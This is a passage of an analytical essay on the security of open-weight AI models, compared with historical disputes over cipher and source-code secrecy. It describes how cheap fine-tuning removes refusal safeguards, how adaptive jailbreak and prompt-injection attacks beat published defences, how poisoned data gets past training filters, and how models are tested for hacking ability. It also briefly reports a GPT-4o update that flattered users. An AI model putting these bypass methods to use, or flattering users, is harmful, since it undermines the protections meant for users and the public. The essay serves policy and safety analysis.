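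Openness does let outsiders check some things. The scripts that load and run a model are ordinary code, and researchers have found malicious ones accompanying models on Hugging Face. If the training data are public, anyone can search them for the questions in a standard test to see whether the model could have learned the answers. People who run their own copy of a model know that the developer has not quietly replaced it with another, which customers of a closed service cannot be sure of.

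### Recall and altered safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have taken back the copies people already had.

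Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Many developers filter the inputs and outputs of a closed model, but someone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the filters off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives more protection, but further training can undo it. *Security practices in AI development* cites an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to do this, and even harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. Nobel and colleagues put the cost at under $200.

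The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will have neither the skill nor the desire to remove safeguards. But one person can remove them and publish the modified model for everybody else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards had appeared within a couple of months of its release.

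Researchers have tried to make models that resist such changes. One approach, unlearning, tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods of this kind withstand only several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. Sometimes the knowledge is still in the model and is only harder to draw out. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this take a lot of work. Ciphers can also be broken with enough work, but a slightly longer key greatly increases the amount needed, and nobody knows how to make altering a model harder in the same way.

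### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

Since knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try not to teach it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the team discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training collection. A more selective version used a second program late in training to keep documents the list had caught by mistake. This selective filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

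The team tested the models with four-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that did not show the choices together. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

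The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. Ordinary retraining on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

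These results are encouraging, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number each model was originally trained on. A government or a well-funded criminal group could mount a much larger attack.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and they answered well when the team gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right text may not need the model. That seems true of a single fact, but less true of a plan that requires understanding and combining fifty papers.

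*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the main result. Leaving a document out of the training data guarantees that the model has learned nothing from it, but a model that knows the surrounding science may still learn the subject quickly. How quickly also depends on the numerical form of the weights, which someone can alter without changing the model's answers. The paper compares the number of retraining steps that filtered and unfiltered models needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the material they were learning.

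| Model | Weights in original form | Weights in changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 steps | 225 steps |
| Filtered | 150 steps | 125 steps |

The filtered model originally learned a little more slowly than the unfiltered one. After the change, it learned just as fast. A different change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered model, without removing any of its knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining. This is a serious objection, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on separate questions after thousands of steps, while these figures measure how quickly a model learns the retraining material itself. Filtering still leaves a model with less knowledge at release, which is useful against people who do not retrain it.

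Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model has about three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two of the later stages of training, and removed it from both. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions.

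Filtering left the model 19 points short of a perfect score instead of 9.5. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lost ability a user could restore with further training. Still, Moonshot kept the model's general programming skills. It was not obvious beforehand that a developer could separate these from hacking ability even this far, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require much the same knowledge.

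Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. One form of filtering had little effect when OpenAI tested it on gpt-oss.

A newer idea is to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate module of the model and leave that module out of the public release. The developer could presumably still give it to approved laboratories, so it would be a little like a key. But unlike a key, which is easy to replace after a theft, a stolen module would keep working for as long as anyone had a copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says researchers have so far shown this method only at small scale. It adds that proposals to protect models with cryptography or special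 hardware are promising but have not been demonstrated on the most capable models.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests and marginal risk

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model or rely on its safeguards after release, but they can at least test beforehand how dangerous it might become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 by making its own harmful versions of the model. The company trained one version on biological tasks with web access and another on hacking exercises, and tried to make each as capable as possible.

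According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could alter the model to reach the level that the company calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The altered versions did not reach High, and they did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model after its internal safety advisers reviewed the tests.

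OpenAI's test of a retrained gpt-oss was much better than asking an unaltered model whether it will help with a crime. OpenAI probably also had better training tools than most attackers, which makes its result more convincing. But the release is permanent, and if someone later invents a better way to train models or connect them to other tools, old copies of gpt-oss could become more capable than anything OpenAI tested.

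OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, which is the right measure for deciding whether to release a single model. If a scammer can already get equally convincing letters from ten other models, withholding an eleventh protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. Nobel and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could have argued that the benefits of open models outweigh their small marginal risk. Instead, he used the analogy with open-source software to claim that they were safer than closed models, which is much harder to defend.

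Marginal risk can mislead when many developers use it in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new open model raises the danger by 5 per cent over the last. Every developer can truthfully say that his release makes little difference. But after ten releases the danger has grown by

$$1.05^{10}-1\approx 0.63,$$

or 63 per cent. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach because it compares each model with a moving target, and because nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. The criticism is fair about OpenAI's second question but not about its first, because the High level does not rise each time somebody releases another model. A fixed limit of that kind stops the gradual increase, provided that the company keeps to it and that other developers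 adopt something similar.

### The lag behind closed models

How much risk a release adds also depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released during most of 2025. To estimate the gap, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from beginners' exercises to problems for specialists. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, the same 32-step test that Mythos Preview had completed in April. It then looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well.

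| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range describes the best open model on each kind of test, and DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network tests. AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from fewer tests. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try to improve their performance. Safeguards hardly affected the results. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were catching up with closed models released before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI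 warned that its estimate could not predict how quickly open models would match those advances.

Kimi K3 gave an early indication the same month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, leading closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any scenario in one of Irregular's harder tests. Closed models began solving some early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer, but the best closed models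 were still clearly more reliable. An open model may therefore show a new ability within months of closed models but take longer to become reliable at it.

AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders, because those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before an equally capable open model arrives. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written when Mythos Preview appeared in April, makes a similar argument for open models, calling a delay of 6 to 18 months a good balance between safety and openness. It adds that earlier fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 passed. It also estimates that running a model as large as Mythos Preview might take around 100 high-end chips and cost $10,000 a day, which means far fewer criminals could use such a model than could download it.

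AISI measured a shorter delay than Interconnects had hoped for, and the cost argument is weaker for the open models that already exist. A long attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices, compared with $85 for either of the two Opus models. A criminal who used the developers' services would risk being noticed, and running a private copy would cost more. But $10,000 a day would not deter a gang that expected to steal millions. Interconnects found the danger of hacking more tangible than the earlier fears, and conceded that releasing a sufficiently capable open model might become hard to justify.

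A delay also helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Four to seven months is too short for the volunteer maintainers, who by November had still not patched most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported. Mozilla, which has paid staff, could probably patch its software in that time.

### Defence in software and in biology

In software, at least, the same model can help both attackers and defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own programs, including old systems that get little attention. This is plausible, since a hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send private code to another company or able to pay specialists to review it. When a model finds a flaw, the hospital can repair it, and an attacker with the same model can then no longer exploit that flaw. Ross Anderson's result that openness helps attackers and defenders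 equally depended on such repairs.

Biology is different, as Dario Amodei argued in July, because protecting the public from a new virus can take years even if defenders have the same model. Advance warning still helps. Özcan and colleagues suggest using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, because that might stop an attacker who already has good instructions. But a company that sells DNA can screen only its own orders, while a software patch protects every computer that installs it.

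The strength of this argument depends on how much models can help an attacker. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* test knowledge, and someone who can answer them may still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI's altered versions of gpt-oss did not reach the company's High level in biology. These results were reassuring about the open models of 2025 but are weak evidence about those of late 2026. A developer deciding whether to release a much stronger model should therefore consider hacking and biology separately and base the decision on whichever is more worrying.

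### Where Kerckhoffs's principle does apply

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to AI most directly as a rule for testing defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites him in arguing that anyone testing a safeguard should assume the attacker knows how it works. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and examined 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model processes for a user.

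The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But they had generally tested them with a fixed list of old attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and kept improving them. Against most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

Two of the defences try to keep a model following its user's instructions, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after any outside text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The team also held a contest in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. As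 with Hobbs and the London locks, a mechanism that had long looked secure failed when someone with a reason to beat it studied how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary AI chips for a day. By that standard, the 17-hour attack in *Deep Ignorance* was a reasonable first test, but surviving it is not enough to show that a model is secure.

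Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if an adversary has the machine, as long as the key is secret. An open-weight model has no equivalent of that key, because anyone who downloads the model has everything, including whatever its developer did to make it refuse requests. The developer of a closed model still controls access and can add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw a version. Policymakers can therefore use the principle to see that an open model's safeguards are weak, but not to strengthen them.

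Keeping some of a model's defences secret may help a little, as Shannon accepted it could with ciphers. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers do better when they can examine a model's guardrails, and that people who know how a developer filters its training data can write poisoned text that gets past the filter. They also think attackers have more reason than researchers to spend money looking for a model's weaknesses. Park and Park began from much the same imbalance and found it favoured openness, but they assumed somebody would repair a flaw once a friendly researcher reported it. Zingg and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for models, largely because nobody can reliably repair their flaws.

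Closed models fail too. People get past their safeguards with carefully written requests, and testing cannot rule this out. *Security practices in AI development* compares the problem with testing a large program, which has too many possible paths to try them all. Testers see only a sample of a model's possible outputs, and a poisoned model could behave perfectly until it was in use. These failures weaken the case for trusting closed developers. They also reduce the marginal risk of releasing an open model, since someone who can already get dangerous help from a closed model gains less from the release. But people misusing a closed model have to keep evading a developer who can monitor them, while people running their own copy of an open model do not.

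Outsiders also need access to weights for some of the research that makes all models safer. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what people know about attacks on language models came from studying open models, and it then applied to closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available, and AISI says that some of its safety research requires open weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also look for weaknesses in an open model and try them on a similar closed one. The closed model's developer can respond to such a weakness, though, so publishing the research is more likely to help with a closed model than with one that people have already downloaded.

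Researchers can do some of this work without the newest and most dangerous model, and closed developers can let auditors examine their models under confidentiality agreements. Microsoft offered governments a similar arrangement for Windows. But the auditors would find the weights as hard to interpret as everyone else does, and the developer would decide who could look and what they could publish.

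## Why officials keep treating openness as a weakness

In disputes over openness since the 1970s, officials have sometimes misunderstood what makes a system secure, and sometimes understood it well enough but had other aims.

| Case | What was open | What officials feared | Who could repair it | Could anyone recall it? | Who proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | The cipher, but not the reasons for its design | Foreigners would get good ciphers | The government, by choosing a new standard | No, it was in hundreds of products | Critics about the key, IBM about the tables |
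| Clipper and export controls | Much of the protocol, but not Skipjack | Police and spies would lose access | The NSA, by redesigning the chip | Chips yes, published code no | Critics about the protocol, the NSA about Skipjack |
| Ciphers in phones, cards and radios | Almost nothing about the ciphers | Attackers would learn from publication; spies would lose access | Makers, often only by replacing equipment | No | Mostly the critics, though TEA2 held up |
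| AES, Dual_EC and post-quantum ciphers | The designs | Little that they said publicly | NIST, most easily before adoption | Standards yes, products slowly | Supporters of open contests; critics of Dual_EC |
| Open-source software in government | The source code | Hackers would read it | Anyone with the skill | No, but patches could replace it | Neither side about which is safer; MITRE about a ban |
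| Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils | The source code | Nobody was looking after it | Maintainers, then every user | No, but patches could replace it | People who doubted that public code gets read |
| NHS England | The source code | AI models would find flaws | NHS England's staff | No, others had copies | Probably GDS, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Open-weight models | The weights, rarely the data | Misuse, hidden faults, reliance on China | The developer, for new copies only | No | Unsettled, but officials were right about recall |

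Officials have clearly misjudged the security of open systems less often than critics tend to suppose. NIST chose AES in public, and after Heartbleed and Log4Shell, American officials mostly looked for ways to support maintainers. In the arguments over DES and Clipper, officials feared that encryption would be too strong. The most likely mistakes are ETSI's long secrecy over its radio ciphers, some Pentagon officials' early doubts about open-source software, and NHS England's blanket closure. Secrecy sometimes helps, so even these were mistakes only if it did little good in those cases.

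### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor, was the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy until January 2001 and worked on encryption policy. He noticed that programmers and soldiers had opposite slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships", and tried to work out when each was right. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) was the first draft of his answer. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the version he published in 2004, in which he considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

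| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Supporters of open source assume that attackers will learn little from a disclosure, while readers will improve the design and other users will learn how to protect themselves. Soldiers assume the reverse, often correctly in the case of an army. An army can recognise its own troops, tell them about a weakness privately and order them to fix it, so publishing the weakness would help only the enemy. A company with millions of customers cannot do this. Swire argued that if Microsoft told only authorised technicians how to fix a flaw in its email program, so many people would need to know that hackers would probably find out too.

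The other two boxes cover less familiar cases. One is information sharing, as when banks warn each other about a new fraud but don't tell the public. The other is the public domain, where everyone already has the information and secrecy achieves nothing.

How much secrecy hinders an attacker depends on five things: how well a hidden defence works against a first attack, how often attackers can try again, how much they learn each time, how easily they tell each other, and how often the defender changes the defence. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make that copy freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance. If he can keep buying copies, and remembers which ways failed, he will need on average

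$$\frac{1+2+3+\dots+12}{12}=6.5$$

attempts. Once he posts the answer on the internet, everyone else needs only one. But suppose the maker picks the safe way in at random for each copy. The attacker then learns nothing from his failures and needs twelve copies on average, and so does everyone he tells.

A cipher's key protects its users in the same way, because stealing one person's key gives an attacker no head start on the next.

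Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that an attacker would never need more than one copy, because he can run any program as often as he likes. Swire replied that this is not true of a program running on someone else's computer. Aitel (2004) quotes the exchange in *Security & Obscurity*. Aitel's point holds for a phone app and Swire's for a web service.

Swire made an exception for surveillance, because secrecy about it can last through repeated attacks. A trespasser discovers a hidden pit by falling into it, but he can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

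Applied to four systems, the model gives quite different answers.

| | Cipher in a police radio | Minefield | Web service | Open-weight model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does secrecy hinder a first attack? | Yes, until someone extracts the cipher | Yes, a great deal | Somewhat | A little |
| Can attackers keep trying? | Yes, on recorded messages | Only at great risk | Yes, but the operator may notice | Yes, in private |
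| Do they learn from each attempt? | Yes | Sometimes, if they survive | Yes, from the replies | Yes, and they can examine the weights |
| Can they share what they learn? | Easily | With difficulty during an attack | Easily | Easily, as a finished model |
| Can the defender change the defence? | The key quickly, the design slowly | Yes, by laying new mines | Often within days | Not in copies already downloaded |

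An army should hide its minefield, but a radio maker should expect attackers to learn how its cipher works. Swire allowed an exception for ciphers when nobody knows how to make a better one, because publishing a weakness then informs attackers without helping anyone repair it. He thought diplomats were in roughly that position early in the twentieth century, when the best codebreakers could read most of their messages.

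The web service is the hardest case to judge, which is why slogans can't easily settle the NHS dispute. Secrecy can gain its operator some time, but attacks take little effort and are frequent. According to Swire, the American military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers in 2001.

Keeping an open-weight model's safeguards secret gives little protection once people have the weights, as with the radio cipher. Publishing the weights may still be unsafe, because the developer cannot replace the copies people already have. Swire's model deals with attacks on a system, so it does not cover misuse of one.

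The model is also hard to apply in practice. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Nobody knows how well criminals share information with each other, either. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. NHS England needs this kind of estimate to know whether closing its code gains enough time for repairs.

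In 2001, security specialists told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed someone else's instructions and didn't know why a step had failed. Today such an attacker can ask an AI model what went wrong, so secrecy probably gives defenders less extra time than it did in 2001.

### Confused keys and visible flaws

It is harder to establish why officials favour secrecy where it does little good. They rarely publish their discussions, so critics often have to infer officials' motives. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Eden accuses NHS England of overreacting but admits he doesn't know what it discussed internally.

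Officials may confuse a secret key with a secret design. *Toward a Taxonomy*, a paper on a US defence website, groups military plans, trade secrets and safe combinations as secrets that give their holder control. That grouping is reasonable in a study of why people keep secrets, but someone used to it might forget that a bank can change a combination in minutes, while plans and trade secrets are harder to replace. The link between this grouping and officials' thinking is only an inference.

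NHS England's own guidance is slightly better evidence. Digital Health News quotes it as warning that public repositories increase the risk of "unintended disclosure of source code". But a team that publishes its code intends to disclose it. The guidance seems to treat deliberate publication the same as an accidental disclosure, such as a password left in the code, although this may just be loose drafting.

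Other officials have understood the distinction. The US government published DES and left only the keys secret, and the reviewers of Skipjack assumed that an attacker would know the cipher. In February 2026, three months before the NHS closure, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions updated its *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, which encourages teams to publish code under security rules. The department pays out benefits, so it has good reason to worry about fraud. Confusion about keys is therefore a weak explanation for a whole policy, though it may explain a sentence in a guidance note.

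Officials may also be comparing the visible flaws of open systems with the hidden flaws of closed ones. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study by the think tank R Street, notes that vulnerabilities in closed AI systems may go undetected for longer because fewer people work on those systems. Yet its main example of the dangers of openness is a flaw in Ray, an open-source tool for running AI programs, which exposed thousands of companies to attack in 2024. R Street blames the openness of such tools but gives no evidence that the attackers found the flaw by reading the code. Closed products such as Windows and SolarWinds have had equally serious failures.

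This explanation fits the NHS case fairly well, because the published lists of flaws found by AI come largely from open projects. It doesn't fit the older disputes over ciphers, because there was no long public list of broken ciphers when the NSA worried about academic cryptography in the 1970s.

### Blame, speed and habit

An official may expect more blame for publishing something than for keeping it secret. In preliminary notes on government agencies, Swire suggested that staff see a large risk in a leak and no matching reward for sharing information sensibly. Agencies also lack the pressure to win customers that may force a software supplier to explain its product, because they can often require their contractors to use a system.

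The Post Office's Horizon accounting software shows how closed code can do harm without making the decision to close it look dangerous. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 sub-postmasters. Marcus Baw, a programmer and specialist in clinical computing, told Digital Health News that someone would have found the faults much sooner if the code had been open. He may be too confident, since OpenSSL's code was public and largely unread, but the accused would have had an unusually strong reason to get somebody to read Horizon's. If the Post Office had published the code and a thief had exploited it, everyone would have known to blame the decision to publish. It is much harder to blame officials for keeping code closed when the result is that nobody could warn them about its faults.

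This account of the incentives is plausible, but it rests on inference too. Publishers do not always get the blame. In the NXP case, the Dutch judge blamed the card's maker rather than the researchers.

There is more direct evidence that closing code appeals to organisations because maintenance is slow. The unnamed source who spoke to Digital Health News in 2025 mentioned a lack of staff. *NHS goes to war against open source* (Eden, 2026) later published a statement attributed to a senior technical person in the NHS, saying the organisation would change its approach "until we're on top of that risk". Both accounts are second-hand, but they describe an organisation that could hide its code in weeks and could not repair it that quickly.

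The Government Digital Service gave a similar diagnosis in guidance that Eden quotes. It described "how quickly leaders may reach for blanket closure in response to uncertainty" and warned that closure "can become a one-way door". So far the warning looks right. As Näder observes, an organisation can withdraw code quickly, but the consequences last long after the public has stopped paying attention. Closure was also harder than it looked. Eden expected reviewing thousands of repositories to take an enormous amount of work, and tens of thousands of NHS web pages referred to them.

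OpenSSF adds that managers without technical training hear briefings about what AI can attack but little about how to defend against it. It says closure "feels decisive" but "is not a security control". This explanation is OpenSSF's inference, and the timing counts against it, because NHS England's retreat from openness seems to have begun before Mythos Preview appeared. Officials at the Government Digital Service also knew about the model and drew the opposite conclusion.

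An older example fits the explanation better. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network failures secret, arguing that terrorists could use them as a "virtual road map" (Schneier, 2004). A list of failures might show terrorists where a network is fragile, but it could also show customers which companies' networks kept failing and give those companies a reason to improve. A briefing on how terrorists choose targets would probably leave out that benefit.

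Another common explanation is that officials carry over habits from military secrecy. Swire noted that the government already has a system for classifying information, so keeping something secret takes little effort. He added that repeated studies had found agencies classifying far too much. Those studies are stronger evidence than most of these explanations have, though they concern national security information in general rather than decisions about ciphers or code.

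Military thinking does not uniformly favour secrecy, however. Fitzgerald (2004) complained that Swire had oversimplified the positions of both soldiers and programmers, and Swire's own draft partly supports this. It contrasts Sun Tzu, who thought all warfare depended on deception, with Clausewitz, who gave deception a small role and preferred to concentrate superior force in the right place. A published cipher with a long key is closer to Clausewitz's approach.

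Military habit explains a good deal about the NSA in the 1970s, but it doesn't fit more recent cases well. The Pentagon came to accept open code, while NHS England, a civilian health service, turned against it.

### Treating "open" as all or nothing

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma blame much of the confusion over AI on the idea that a model is either open or closed. They divide an AI system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operating controls and records, the application built on top, and the people involved. A developer can make each part more or less open, with different effects. Publishing the training data might help outsiders find out why a model is biased, while publishing the weights lets them run it.

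The paper finds the same simplification in several official documents. The Commerce Department's 2024 report dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treated "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing, and the EU's AI Act was not much more precise. A bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives was an exception, describing a continuum of openness.

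People who treat openness as a weakness can blame it for a fault in another part of the system. R Street lists DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of open AI and mentions that researchers found exposed chat histories and access keys. The chat histories came from DeepSeek's online service and are not in the weights people download. The service would have needed the same protection if the company had never released a model. The Department of Homeland Security similarly used flaws in DeepSeek's phone app as evidence about the models.

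But Nobel and his colleagues are a little too harsh on the Commerce Department. The weights deserve most of the attention if the worry is misuse, because a criminal can use them without the training data or anyone's permission. The open/closed binary is less useful if the worry is a hidden fault, because finding one may require the parts that most "open" developers keep private.

Critics of secrecy can also treat disclosure as all or nothing. When Swire's article appeared, David Byrden objected to its premise that disclosure "cannot both help and hurt security". In a message that Farber (2004) forwarded in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden pointed out that supporters of disclosure had never wanted to disclose everything. The British rules before the NHS closure already provided for selective disclosure, but NHS England replaced them with what it called a "default-closed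 posture".

### Who gains from secrecy and from openness

Secrecy can be sensible for an organisation but bad for everyone else. Swire gives the example of a dominant software company that would lose $100 by revealing more about its security, while 100 customers would each save $10, or $1,000 in total. The company may still keep quiet because the customers have nowhere else to go.

Microsoft's position in 2002 fits this example, since it had a monopoly to protect. In 2026 it signed a letter praising openness. Its business had changed a great deal by then, though the evidence may also have changed its mind.

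Openness can be profitable too. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of a later article by Swire, notes that a software company may attract business by using an open standard. Commercial interests such as this, or Nvidia's in open models, help predict which side a company will take. They explain little about NHS England, which had no competitor to keep out.

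### When officials understand the argument and reject it

Officials who oppose openness often haven't made a mistake, though all these explanations assume they have. An official can accept that publishing a cipher makes it stronger and oppose publication for that reason. A useful test is whether he would still object if openness made the system impossible to break. Admiral Inman and the designers of Clipper would have objected even more strongly, while NHS England would presumably have had no reason to object.

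Some of these officials wanted access. Swire, who favoured openness for most computer security, thought agencies should keep their surveillance methods secret. In the First World War, British intelligence deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to see it without prompting the Germans to change their codes. They made the leak look as if it had come from inside the Mexican government and went on reading German messages, which public scrutiny of their methods would not have helped them do.

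Others wanted delay. Swire wrote that the United States relies on having better technology than its adversaries, so its armed forces have reason to slow the spread of an idea even if other countries will eventually learn it. The NSA probably gained more than a decade from keeping differential cryptanalysis secret. A secret can be worth keeping for ten years, so critics who reply that secrets always get out have not answered this argument.

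The third aim is to control misuse, and officials have their strongest case for it in the disputes over AI. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that those models were safe and to accept duties that continued after release. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Nobel and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models could not have met its terms, and treat the bill as an example of what all-or-nothing thinking leads to. But a legislator who understood every component of an AI system might have written much the same bill, because developers really do lack the ability to update or withdraw an open-weight model after release.

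This counterargument does not fit the NHS closure or the Pentagon's early doubts, where officials said they were trying to protect their own systems. A policy with a coherent aim can also fail to achieve it, as the export rules did when they left American websites open to attack fifteen years later. Officials pursuing access or delay have also often described their policy simply as security. The railways and utilities that bought TEA1, for example, were not told of the policy's aim and so could not object to it.
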